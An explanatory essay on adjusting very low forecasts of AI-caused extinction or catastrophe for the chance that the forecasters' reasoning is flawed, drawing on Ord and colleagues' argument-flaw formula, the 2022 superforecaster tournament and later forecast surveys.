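# Correcting very low forecasts of AI catastrophe for errors in the forecasters' reasoning

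## What an argument-flaw floor is

An argument-flaw floor is the lowest probability an event can have after allowing for the chance that the argument that it is unlikely is wrong. The idea comes from the study of rare disasters, which experts often estimate to have probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion. These estimates depend on reasoning that may contain mistakes. When a mistake is much more likely than the disaster, most of the disaster's probability may come from the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

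The same idea now appears in disputes about artificial intelligence. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year) put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, or roughly 1 in 260. A critic can object that people who reason about a new technology over most of a century are wrong far more often than 1 time in 260, so no one can justify a figure that low. The forecaster can reply that humanity could survive even if the reasoning is faulty, so the chance of an error is not the chance of extinction. Weighing these two arguments takes a little probability theory.

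### Probability as degree of belief

The figure of 0.38% is not a frequency, because nobody can run the century many times over and count the extinctions. It measures how strongly someone believes that the event will happen. The British statistician Dennis Lindley, a leading advocate of this view of probability, explained it through gambles. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, compares two bets with the same prize. One pays if the player draws a white ball at random from an urn, the other if the event in question happens. If the player does not mind which bet he holds, his probability for the event equals the share of white balls in the urn. A forecaster who says 0.38% therefore feels the same about extinction through AI as about drawing one of 38 white balls from an urn of 10,000. (Lindley also thought that a gamble means something only if somebody can settle it. Nobody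 would be left to collect on extinction, so here the urn is a thought experiment.)

A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. In Lindley's example, a geneticist knows that a plant will be red, pink or white. If she gives red a probability of 0.4 and pink 0.2, she is committed to 0.6 for a coloured plant (red or pink), whether or not she has thought about it. The correction for flawed arguments likewise works out what a person's other beliefs already commit them to.

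Probability in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, nonetheless counts the test as a risk to humanity's existence, because given what people knew then, there was some subjective probability of disaster, and people have to base their decisions on such probabilities. An argument for safety is likewise either sound or unsound, and until someone finds out which, a careful person assigns a probability to its being sound.

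### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians call their rule against complete certainty Cromwell's law, after Oliver Cromwell. In the summer of 1650 Cromwell had his army outside Edinburgh and was trying to persuade the Scottish church, the Kirk, to stop supporting the return of Charles II, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from the Statistical Laboratory in Cambridge. In a letter he wrote on 3 August, printed that year as *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*, he asked the ministers whether everything they said agreed infallibly with the word of God, then begged them, "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken."

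Lindley borrowed the name 330 years later. He proposed that, when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, nobody should give any of them a probability of zero. The rule is usually stated more broadly, as never giving probability zero or one to anything that is not a matter of logic. Lindley made this exception himself, saying that someone who has established the millionth digit of pi by a long and accurate calculation may be certain of it.

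Lindley bases the rule on how evidence changes belief. By Bayes' theorem, a person's new probability for a hypothesis is proportional to the old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the old probability is zero, the new one is also zero, however strong the evidence for the hypothesis. Lindley gives the example of a scientist who is sure that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like the tosses of a fair coin, and so gives every alternative a probability of zero. After a hundred zeros in a row, this scientist still expects a one next time with probability one half.

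Evidence can raise a very small probability, but not a probability of zero. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis one chance in a trillion, then finds four independent pieces of evidence, each a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Each piece multiplies the odds by a thousand, so together they bring the odds to about even. On a logarithmic scale, one in a trillion is twelve factors of ten below even odds, which is a finite distance. Zero is infinitely far below, and Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that only infinitely strong evidence could move a belief from a finite starting point to zero.

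Cromwell's rule forbids a forecast of zero but allows any other low forecast, even one in a trillion, so a superforecaster at 0.38% easily satisfies it. A critic who claims that no reasonable person can go below 1% needs more than this rule. The critic has to estimate how likely the forecaster's reasoning is to be mistaken, and how likely catastrophe would be if it were.

### The formula

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to adjust a very low risk estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. If a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion, the paper considers it naïve to adopt that figure directly. The figure is the probability of the catastrophe *given that the report's argument is sound*, and the argument may contain an error that its writers did not notice.

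Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the catastrophe can come about in only two ways: together with a sound argument, or together with an unsound one. The addition rule says that the probabilities of the two cases sum to the total:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The multiplication rule turns each joint probability into a product, the probability of the condition times the probability of the catastrophe under that condition:

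P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar reads "given". Ord and colleagues' formula is no more than this, and anyone whose beliefs fit together in Lindley's sense is bound by it. Three letters make it easier to handle. Write p for the stated forecast, the probability that the forecaster gives before any correction. Write e for the flaw chance, the probability that the reasoning contains an error that matters to its conclusion. Write q for the risk if flawed, the probability of the catastrophe supposing that the reasoning is wrong. Then:

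P(X) = (1 − e)p + eq

The term (1 − e)p cannot be negative, so the probability of the catastrophe is at least e times q. That product is the argument-flaw floor. The floor does not depend on p, so refining the argument until p is one in a trillion will not lower it unless the refinements also make a flaw less likely or less dangerous.

Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely and gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. The sound-argument term is then just under one in a billion, and the floor is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes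 from the floor. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report's argument was flawed.

The formula counts e once and assumes that p leaves out the forecaster's doubts about the argument. Ord and colleagues hold that this must be so when p comes from the argument alone, because no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed; that would require a further argument about the first. But a forecaster can decide that her reasoning deserves only limited trust and adjust her number before she announces it. The result is an all-things-considered forecast, and applying the formula to it corrects for the same doubt twice.

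### When the correction matters, and in which direction

A little rearrangement shows what the formula does to a forecast:

P(X) = p + e(q − p)

The correction is the flaw chance, e, multiplied by the gap between the risk if flawed and the stated forecast, so its absolute size can never exceed e. Lindley used the same split in 1980 for a statistical model that might be false. He argued that if the model is very probably right, a scientist can calculate as if it were certainly right, because the answer will shift by less than 2e. (The shift is in fact at most e, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than one.) For a probability of 40% and a flaw chance of one in a thousand, the shift is at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to matter. But a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than a forecast of one in a billion. Lindley and Ord's group agree on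 the arithmetic and differ in the probabilities they consider, since his conclusion suits moderate ones and theirs concerns very small ones.

If the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is flawed are both one in a thousand, as in the example, the formula gives the following results for different stated forecasts.

| Stated forecast | Corrected forecast | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million | about 1,000 times higher |
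| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | twice as high |
| 0.38% | 0.3797% | very slightly lower |
| 10% | 9.99% | very slightly lower |

The bottom two rows go down because a risk if flawed of 0.1% is smaller than the forecast itself. With the numbers from the best-known example in the literature, the superforecasters' 0.38% changes only slightly, and it falls, whereas the critic argues that it is too low. For the floor alone to reach 1%, e times q has to be at least 0.01. A flaw chance of 10% with a risk if flawed of 10% would be enough, as would 50% with 2%. These are substantial claims about forecasters and about AI, and the formula provides no evidence for them.

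Ord and colleagues concede that, for an arbitrary forecast, a flaw in the reasoning could mean the true risk is either lower or higher than stated. But at one in a billion there is almost no room below, so practically any value of q will be higher than p and will raise the total. Similarly, doubt about the argument lowers forecasts very close to certainty. At 0.38% there is still far more room above than below, but the claim that q is higher than 0.38% needs a supporting reason.

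Whether this correction is worth making depends on the stakes. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is negligible, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths, which Ord and colleagues think clearly deserves attention.

They also address the objection that the approach is hopeless because any argument may be flawed, so the doubt can never go away. They reply that the doubt can shrink. If a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion, both have to fail before the conclusion loses its support, which is less likely than one failing. The method itself may also be wrong. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that it is, and that in that case the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value. Giving the remaining 10% weight to the method's estimate of one in a million produces an average of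 about one in ten million, which is a tenth of the method's estimate but still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander (2010) made the same point to a wider audience in a blog post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines that the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight have built a model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. That number is the confidence *inside* the argument. A sensible reader's confidence *outside* it should be a good deal lower, even if the model is all the evidence there is, because the forecast could be wrong in ways that each happen more than once in a billion times. A political scientist may have made a mistake in reasoning, a programmer may have left a bug that ruins the results, or someone on the staff may have swapped the two candidates when publishing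 them.

Alexander gives a more general answer than Ord's group to the objection that errors go both ways. People need strong information to move far from a prior belief. If that information turns out to be bad, they should move back towards the prior, which is about 50% for a two-candidate election with no other evidence. His example is a madman who says an angel told him the incumbent has a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. No one would argue that the figure should be accepted because it is as likely to be too low as too high.

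Alexander proposes setting q to the probability one would have given without the argument. Someone who is 99% confident in an argument can then let it lower her probability by a factor of a hundred at most, however small a probability the argument gives, because she keeps one percent of her earlier probability. His example of a person who ignored this limit is a creationist who multiplied out the odds against a living cell assembling by chance, got one in 10 to the power 4,478,296, and took this for the probability that life arose without God. The multiplication may well have been correct, but the creationist left out the chance that the calculation did not apply to the question.

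The proposal also explains why some very small probabilities need no correction. Bob holds one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, so his chance of winning is one in a billion. Alexander might be wrong about how lotteries work; for example, the draw could be rigged. But he has no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so the probability he gives Bob if he has misunderstood the lottery is also one in a billion. Since q equals p, the correction is zero. Alexander notes one exception, which is that the commissioner might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. That is probably more likely than one in a billion, so it accounts for most of Bob's chance of "winning".

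The lottery example shows that a probability can be that low and still be reasonable, so calling a forecast overconfident is not enough. A critic who invokes the floor must also explain how an error in the reasoning would make the event more likely.

The economist John Kay has described the same confusion in finance. In *I often think it's comical*, he reports that he and Mervyn King call it the Viniar fallacy, after a former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs who described the start of the financial crisis in 2007 as a "25 standard deviation event". It may have been one under the bank's model. Kay objects that people treat a probability derived from a model as a description of the world, and forget to ask how likely the model is to describe the world at all.

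Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that when a scientific analysis assigns an existential catastrophe an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis has a hidden, crucial flaw may easily be much greater. He added that the chance of the catastrophe given such a flaw may be fairly high, in which case most of the risk comes from the uncertainty of the assessment. He thought the effect was strongest for poorly understood natural phenomena, complex social dynamics and new technology, and AI involves the last two. The size of the floor depends heavily on what "fairly high" means. Ord and colleagues had assumed, for illustration, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. Most of the disagreement about whether the floor matters for AI is about where the chance lies between that figure and "fairly high".

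### Theory, model and calculation

Estimating the chance that an argument is flawed requires knowing how it can go wrong. Risk analysts usually separate uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its parameters. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the background theory. They divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations.

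To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer starts with a *theory* of gravity, such as Newton's or Einstein's. The theory is too general to give an answer on its own, so she combines it with the observed positions, speeds and masses to make a *model*, choosing what to leave out, perhaps the inner structure of the bodies or the other planets. Then she performs the *calculations*. Ord's group ask only that the theory be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features to the required precision. Newtonian mechanics is false but adequate for many purposes, though not for the orbits of electrons.

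An argument can fail in its calculation, its model or its theory. A calculation error lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when a piece of Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units and NASA's software expected metric ones. A model fails when its makers understand the physics but leave out something that matters, as the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test did in 1954. The paper's example of a failure of theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate, based on the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat, that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not allow for the heat of radioactive decay because nobody yet knew about it, whereas a geologist who left it out today would be making a modelling error.

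The division gives a way to build up the flaw chance from smaller judgements. Write T for "the theories are adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculations are correct". Arithmetic can be right or wrong whatever the merits of the physics, so C is independent of T and M, and the chance that the whole argument is sound is:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The middle factor has to stay conditional on the theory, because a model built on a bad theory, as Kelvin's was, is less likely to be adequate. Someone who assigns 99% to each of the three factors gets a flaw chance of about 3%, thirty times the 0.1% in the one-in-a-billion example. Ord and colleagues called that 0.1% rather optimistic, based on how often journals retract papers.

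Ord and colleagues had physics and engineering in mind, but they use "theory" loosely enough to cover the accepted practice of a field, and their example is the efficient market hypothesis in economics. Their scheme therefore also fits a forecast about AI. The theory might be that past frequencies are the best guide to unprecedented events. The model would be the choice of which past events to count, for instance earlier technologies that people feared, or extinctions of other species. The calculation may take a few lines. Errors in the sums are the easiest to catch, but rechecking them would do little to reduce the flaw chance, because nearly all of it comes from the theory and the model. Ord and colleagues also warn that these two parts are open to expectation bias, the tendency of people who want a particular answer to build a model that gives it. They expect this bias from both safety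 advocates and protesters.

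## Pin down the low forecast: event, date and method

To use the formula, a reader needs a stated forecast, p, and must know exactly what it is a forecast of. The superforecasters' 0.38% is their median answer, in October 2022 after months of discussion, to a question about extinction by 2100. The same people gave a figure more than five times higher for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a figure almost four thousand times lower for extinction by 2030. The way someone asks the question can change the answer even more.

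### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The economist Ezra Karger runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explains that he and Tetlock wanted to run the tournament because the best-known estimates of existential risks were one person's opinion, and nobody had put the same carefully defined questions to a large group. Those estimates were in a table in *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*.

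The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the other results, gives these numbers, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses them. The tournament's full report divides the 80 experts into 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. Hadshar's own table also has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 she counts in total.

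Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and asked them to revise. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

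Participants could earn money for persuasion and for accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores.

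People with high reciprocal scores know what other participants think. Hadshar reports some evidence that they also forecast well over short periods, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters, 16 people, had a median of 0.088% for extinction through AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for the whole group. The figure for the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, was 0.24%. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another well, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a small community and have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their higher scores may be weak evidence of good judgement about the future.

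Participants mostly failed to persuade each other. Between the first, private stage and the end, the median forecast fell from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI experts. The gap about halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on the change, which could have come from the debate or from the news at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists as a main finding that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Only short-term forecasts have been tested against outcomes so far, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

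### Extinction, catastrophe and the date

The tournament counted it as extinction if AI wiped out humanity or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. A separate question asked about a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. At today's population that is over 800 million people. For each event, participants gave a probability for three horizons (the dates by which it must happen). These are the medians:

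| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction through AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe through AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe through AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%, but the chance that it causes a catastrophe above 2%. Someone who cites the extinction figure as evidence that AI is very unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people is citing the forecast for the wrong event. The choice of event can also change which risk ranks higher. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against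 0.074%).

The forecasters' reasons help explain the difference. Those at the low end argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, that an AI would gain little from the great effort of reaching the millions of people in very remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. These arguments apply mainly to extinction, and do much less to rule out the deaths of one person in ten. Their other arguments apply to both events: progress in AI might stall without new breakthroughs, governments might regulate it successfully, and people might see the danger and refuse to give AI control of critical systems. A critic who wants to estimate the chance that the reasoning is flawed has to begin with arguments like these.

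The forecast for 2050 is only 0.03%, so more than nine tenths of the 0.38% falls in the second half of the century, for which the superforecasters' record is least relevant. The forecast for 2030 is one in a million, the kind of very small figure that concerned Ord and colleagues.

A forecast also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the world. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here means, roughly, cheap AI systems that can replace human labour entirely or transform the economy just as deeply. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. In the tournament, without that assumption, the same 78 had given a median of 0.225% by 2100.

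These numbers allow a rough consistency test. The total risk must be at least the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the risk given AGI by 2070. If the risk given AGI is 1% and the total is 0.225%, the chance of AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5%. But Karger reports that the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, by the tournament's definition, in 2060. The two can still be compatible, because that definition was a long list of capabilities, which may be easier to reach than replacing all human labour. Medians for different questions can also come from different people, so they need not be consistent with each other. A single forecaster who gave all these numbers under one definition would have to change at least one of them.

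### Whose forecast it is

Half of the superforecasters gave 0.38% or more. The median is a sensible summary because a few extreme answers have little effect on it, but it doesn't show how much people disagree. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.1%. A reader who gives all ten equal weight should use the mean as their probability. For risks close to zero, the mean is often much higher than the median, because an answer can be far above the median but only slightly below it.

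A confidence interval for the median forecast does not show how uncertain each forecaster was. Commenters on the institute's announcement noticed that the 95% interval for the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk was narrow: its upper end was only about twice its lower end. Another commenter pointed out that the interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the superforecasters' median.

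Who took part also matters. Three superforecasters told Karger they did not want to join because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. But 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard human extinction as a leading concern. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be too high or too low.

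Other forecasters with strong records are less optimistic. After his 2023 forecasting contest, Scott Alexander named Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and the forecasting group Samotsvety among those that had done especially well. A commenter on the institute's announcement observed that both put the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster in the tournament did, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that this might be confirmation bias. Hadshar reports that Metaculus forecast a 1.9% chance of extinction through AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median, and a 3.99% chance of a catastrophe.

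Hadshar also lists Ord's 10% estimate, but this is for an existential catastrophe by 2120. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen even if many people survive. The gap between 10% and 0.38% therefore reflects differences between the two questions as well as disagreement about AI.

### Forecasts in 2026

The institute has newer figures from two sources. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Each figure lies between their forecasts for that date assuming slow and rapid AI progress. LEAP closely follows the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, in which over a tenth of humanity dies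 within five years.

The other is a dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models each search the web every week and submit probabilities with a short rationale, and the dashboard shows the median. At its launch in September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

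The institute takes the models seriously mainly because one of them matched the superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions in July 2026. Like the superforecasters' own record, this result is little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2100 are, because questions can be scored only after they resolve.

AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to those of the AI experts in 2022 (5% and 12%), while the LEAP experts' figures are less than half as high. LEAP asked different people a slightly different question, so its lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried. For 2030, the LEAP experts' 0.3% is close to the 2022 experts' 0.35%, but it covers four and a half years instead of about eight, so the risk per year is about one and a half times as high.

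Superforecasters also take part in LEAP, and they are no longer more optimistic than experts when the question is about a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters therefore expect AI to cause serious harm, and the very low numbers they gave in 2022 were for a far larger disaster.

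As of 2026, a forecast below 1% is usually about extinction or about a date only a few years away. Every median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 in this section, whether from 2022 or 2026, is above 2%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gave probabilities as low as 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. But Karger says the same sceptics gave a probability of about 30% to a broader group of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

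The choice of event and date affects the argument-flaw floor. A critic of a 0.3% forecast for 2030 has to describe an error in the reasoning that could hide a way for AI to kill a tenth of humanity within about four years. For a forecast of extinction by 2100, the error has to hide a way for AI to kill nearly everyone, but over more than seventy years. The risk if the argument is flawed, q, has to refer to the same event and date as the stated forecast, or the formula combines answers to two different questions.

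### How the question changes the answer

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public the tournament's questions about extinction. Their median forecasts were 2% for extinction through AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. Karger's team then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of eight to ten unlikely events with the known probability of each. The median forecasts were now one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for all causes.

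The first of these answers had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had learned anything about AI. The list may have pulled people towards small numbers. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. Karger suggests that they may have had no idea which small number was right, or may have used the bottom of the scale to say that the risk was very low.

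Asking for a percentage can instead raise the forecast, since people mostly use percentages for things with a reasonable chance of happening. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%.

A scale of known risks can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the US was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000. She changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. The comparison helped because stings and lightning are similar risks and records exist for both. A list of accidental deaths can't help as much with estimating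 the risk of extinction through AI, which is a different kind of risk and has no record of past cases.

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the list on superforecasters or experts, so it was unclear whether this affects the 0.38%. One of the institute's employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on them because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much weaker effect could still be enormous. If the list lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only a thousand, 0.38% would become about one in 260,000.

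That would greatly change how much the correction matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is. With a stated forecast of 0.38%, the corrected figure is 0.44%. With a stated forecast of one in 260,000, it is 0.1%, about 260 times the original. The possibility of flawed reasoning contributes 0.1 percentage points to both corrected figures, which is less than a quarter of the first and almost all of the second. The reader's own 10% and 1% are also answers to questions, so they are open to the same influence.

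Wording can also change what a percentage means. LEAP's first report included forecasts about three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, when at most they were the probability that a scenario would match reality better than the other two. The institute agreed to correct this. The two probabilities can differ a good deal, because a world can be closest to the "rapid" description without fitting it well.

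The same commenter also suggested that the survey's answers may not be probabilities, because it had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and 60% the moderate one would write 30% for slow, even though she is certain that the panel as a whole will not favour it.

### A checklist for reading a low forecast

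1. Find the exact event. Note how many people have to die, how quickly, and how direct a cause AI has to be. AIRO, for example, counts a catastrophe only if AI is its "proximate cause", so a war that AI merely made more likely might not qualify.
2. Write down the horizon and the date of the forecast. An old forecast for 2030 covered more years than a new one does, and its maker knew less about current AI.
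3. Check for assumptions, such as the arrival of AGI or slow progress. A conditional forecast is p only for someone who accepts the condition.
4. Look at who answered, how many of them there were, and who refused or dropped out. If the figure is a median, look for the mean and the individual answers too.
5. Find out what the forecasters saw when they answered. A blank box for a percentage and a list of rare events can produce very different numbers.
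6. Ask what earned them a reward. For distant dates it was probably agreement with other forecasters.
7. Make sure that the number is a probability of the event itself, and convert it to "one in so many". It is easy to miss the difference between 0.01% and 0.0001%, but one in ten thousand and one in a million look nothing alike.
8. Read the reasons. The flaw chance depends on the argument, so two forecasters who both say 0.38% can need quite different corrections.

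## Find out whether the forecast already allows for its own errors

The sceptics' strongest reply to the argument-flaw floor is that their forecasts already take everything into account, including possible flaws in their own reasoning, so applying the formula to them counts the same doubt twice.

Suppose a forecaster's reasoning alone implies a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she has made an error that matters, and that the risk would be 3% if she had. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%, so she reports 0.39%. A critic who shares her 10% and 3%, but mistakes 0.39% for the result of her reasoning alone, applies the formula again and gets 0.65%. A second critic who does the same to that figure gets 0.89%. With more repetitions, the figure approaches 3%, the risk she would report if she were certain she had made such an error.

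A critic who thinks she allowed too little for error should replace her allowance with his own. If he puts the chance of a flaw at 20%, her forecast before any allowance rises from 0.1% to 0.68%. Applying the 20% to her published 0.39% instead gives 0.91%, which is too high because it counts both allowances. He therefore needs the 0.1%, a figure forecasters seldom publish.

### Telling an argument's output from a considered judgement

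Some forecasters separate the probability a model gives from their final forecast, which allows for errors in the model. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere, who forecasts with the Samotsvety group, describes how he might use someone else's model of when advanced AI will arrive. He would enter his own assumptions, get a probability, and then add more uncertainty. He has a weak impression that some of the people most worried about AI skip the last step, so high forecasts can need this correction as much as low ones.

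*In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on how far to defer to other people, argues that it is usually more helpful for people to publish the probability they reach from their own view of the evidence, before adjusting for others' opinions. Otherwise, readers who pool many people's opinions would count some of them several times. In the essay's example, a person would publish 0.8, even though the opinions of equally competent people bring their all-things-considered probability down to 0.6. A forecaster who follows this advice publishes a number that still needs correcting.

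The best clue is how the forecaster got the number. If it came from multiplying a list of probabilities, running a simulation or extending a trend, it depends on that calculation being right, unless the forecaster describes a later adjustment. If she gives only reasons and a final figure, the reader has to ask her how likely her reasoning is to be wrong and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case. A forecast that allows for error must be at least as high as the product of her two answers. If she forecasts 0.38% but gives a 5% chance that her reasoning is wrong and a 10% risk of catastrophe in that case, the product is 0.5%, so her forecast can't already allow for error.

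In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggests asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He treats whatever remains as ignorance, writes all three as numbers that add up to one, and shows that very different sets of numbers can give the same probability. By his conversion, 0.38% could come from a person who is 0.38% certain of extinction and 99.62% certain of survival, or from a person who is 99% ignorant and divides the last 1% in the same proportion.

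The ignorant forecaster gets to 0.38% only by assuming that the part she knows nothing about resembles the part she knows about. This sets the formula's risk if flawed equal to the stated forecast, so the correction is zero, as it was for Bob's lottery ticket. There was a good reason to assume this for the lottery, but she would have to supply one for AI.

### A forecast made by multiplication

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) show their full calculation. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which defined transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten steps and give each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded.

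| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry builds cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Output of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
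| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* forecasts a technology and doesn't directly estimate the risk of extinction. To derive a low forecast of catastrophe from it, a reader would have to assume that AI short of the paper's standard can't cause one. Sanders seems unlikely to share that view. In the forum discussion of the paper, he calls himself very bullish on AI progress and says he finds the creation of entities more powerful than humanity frightening.

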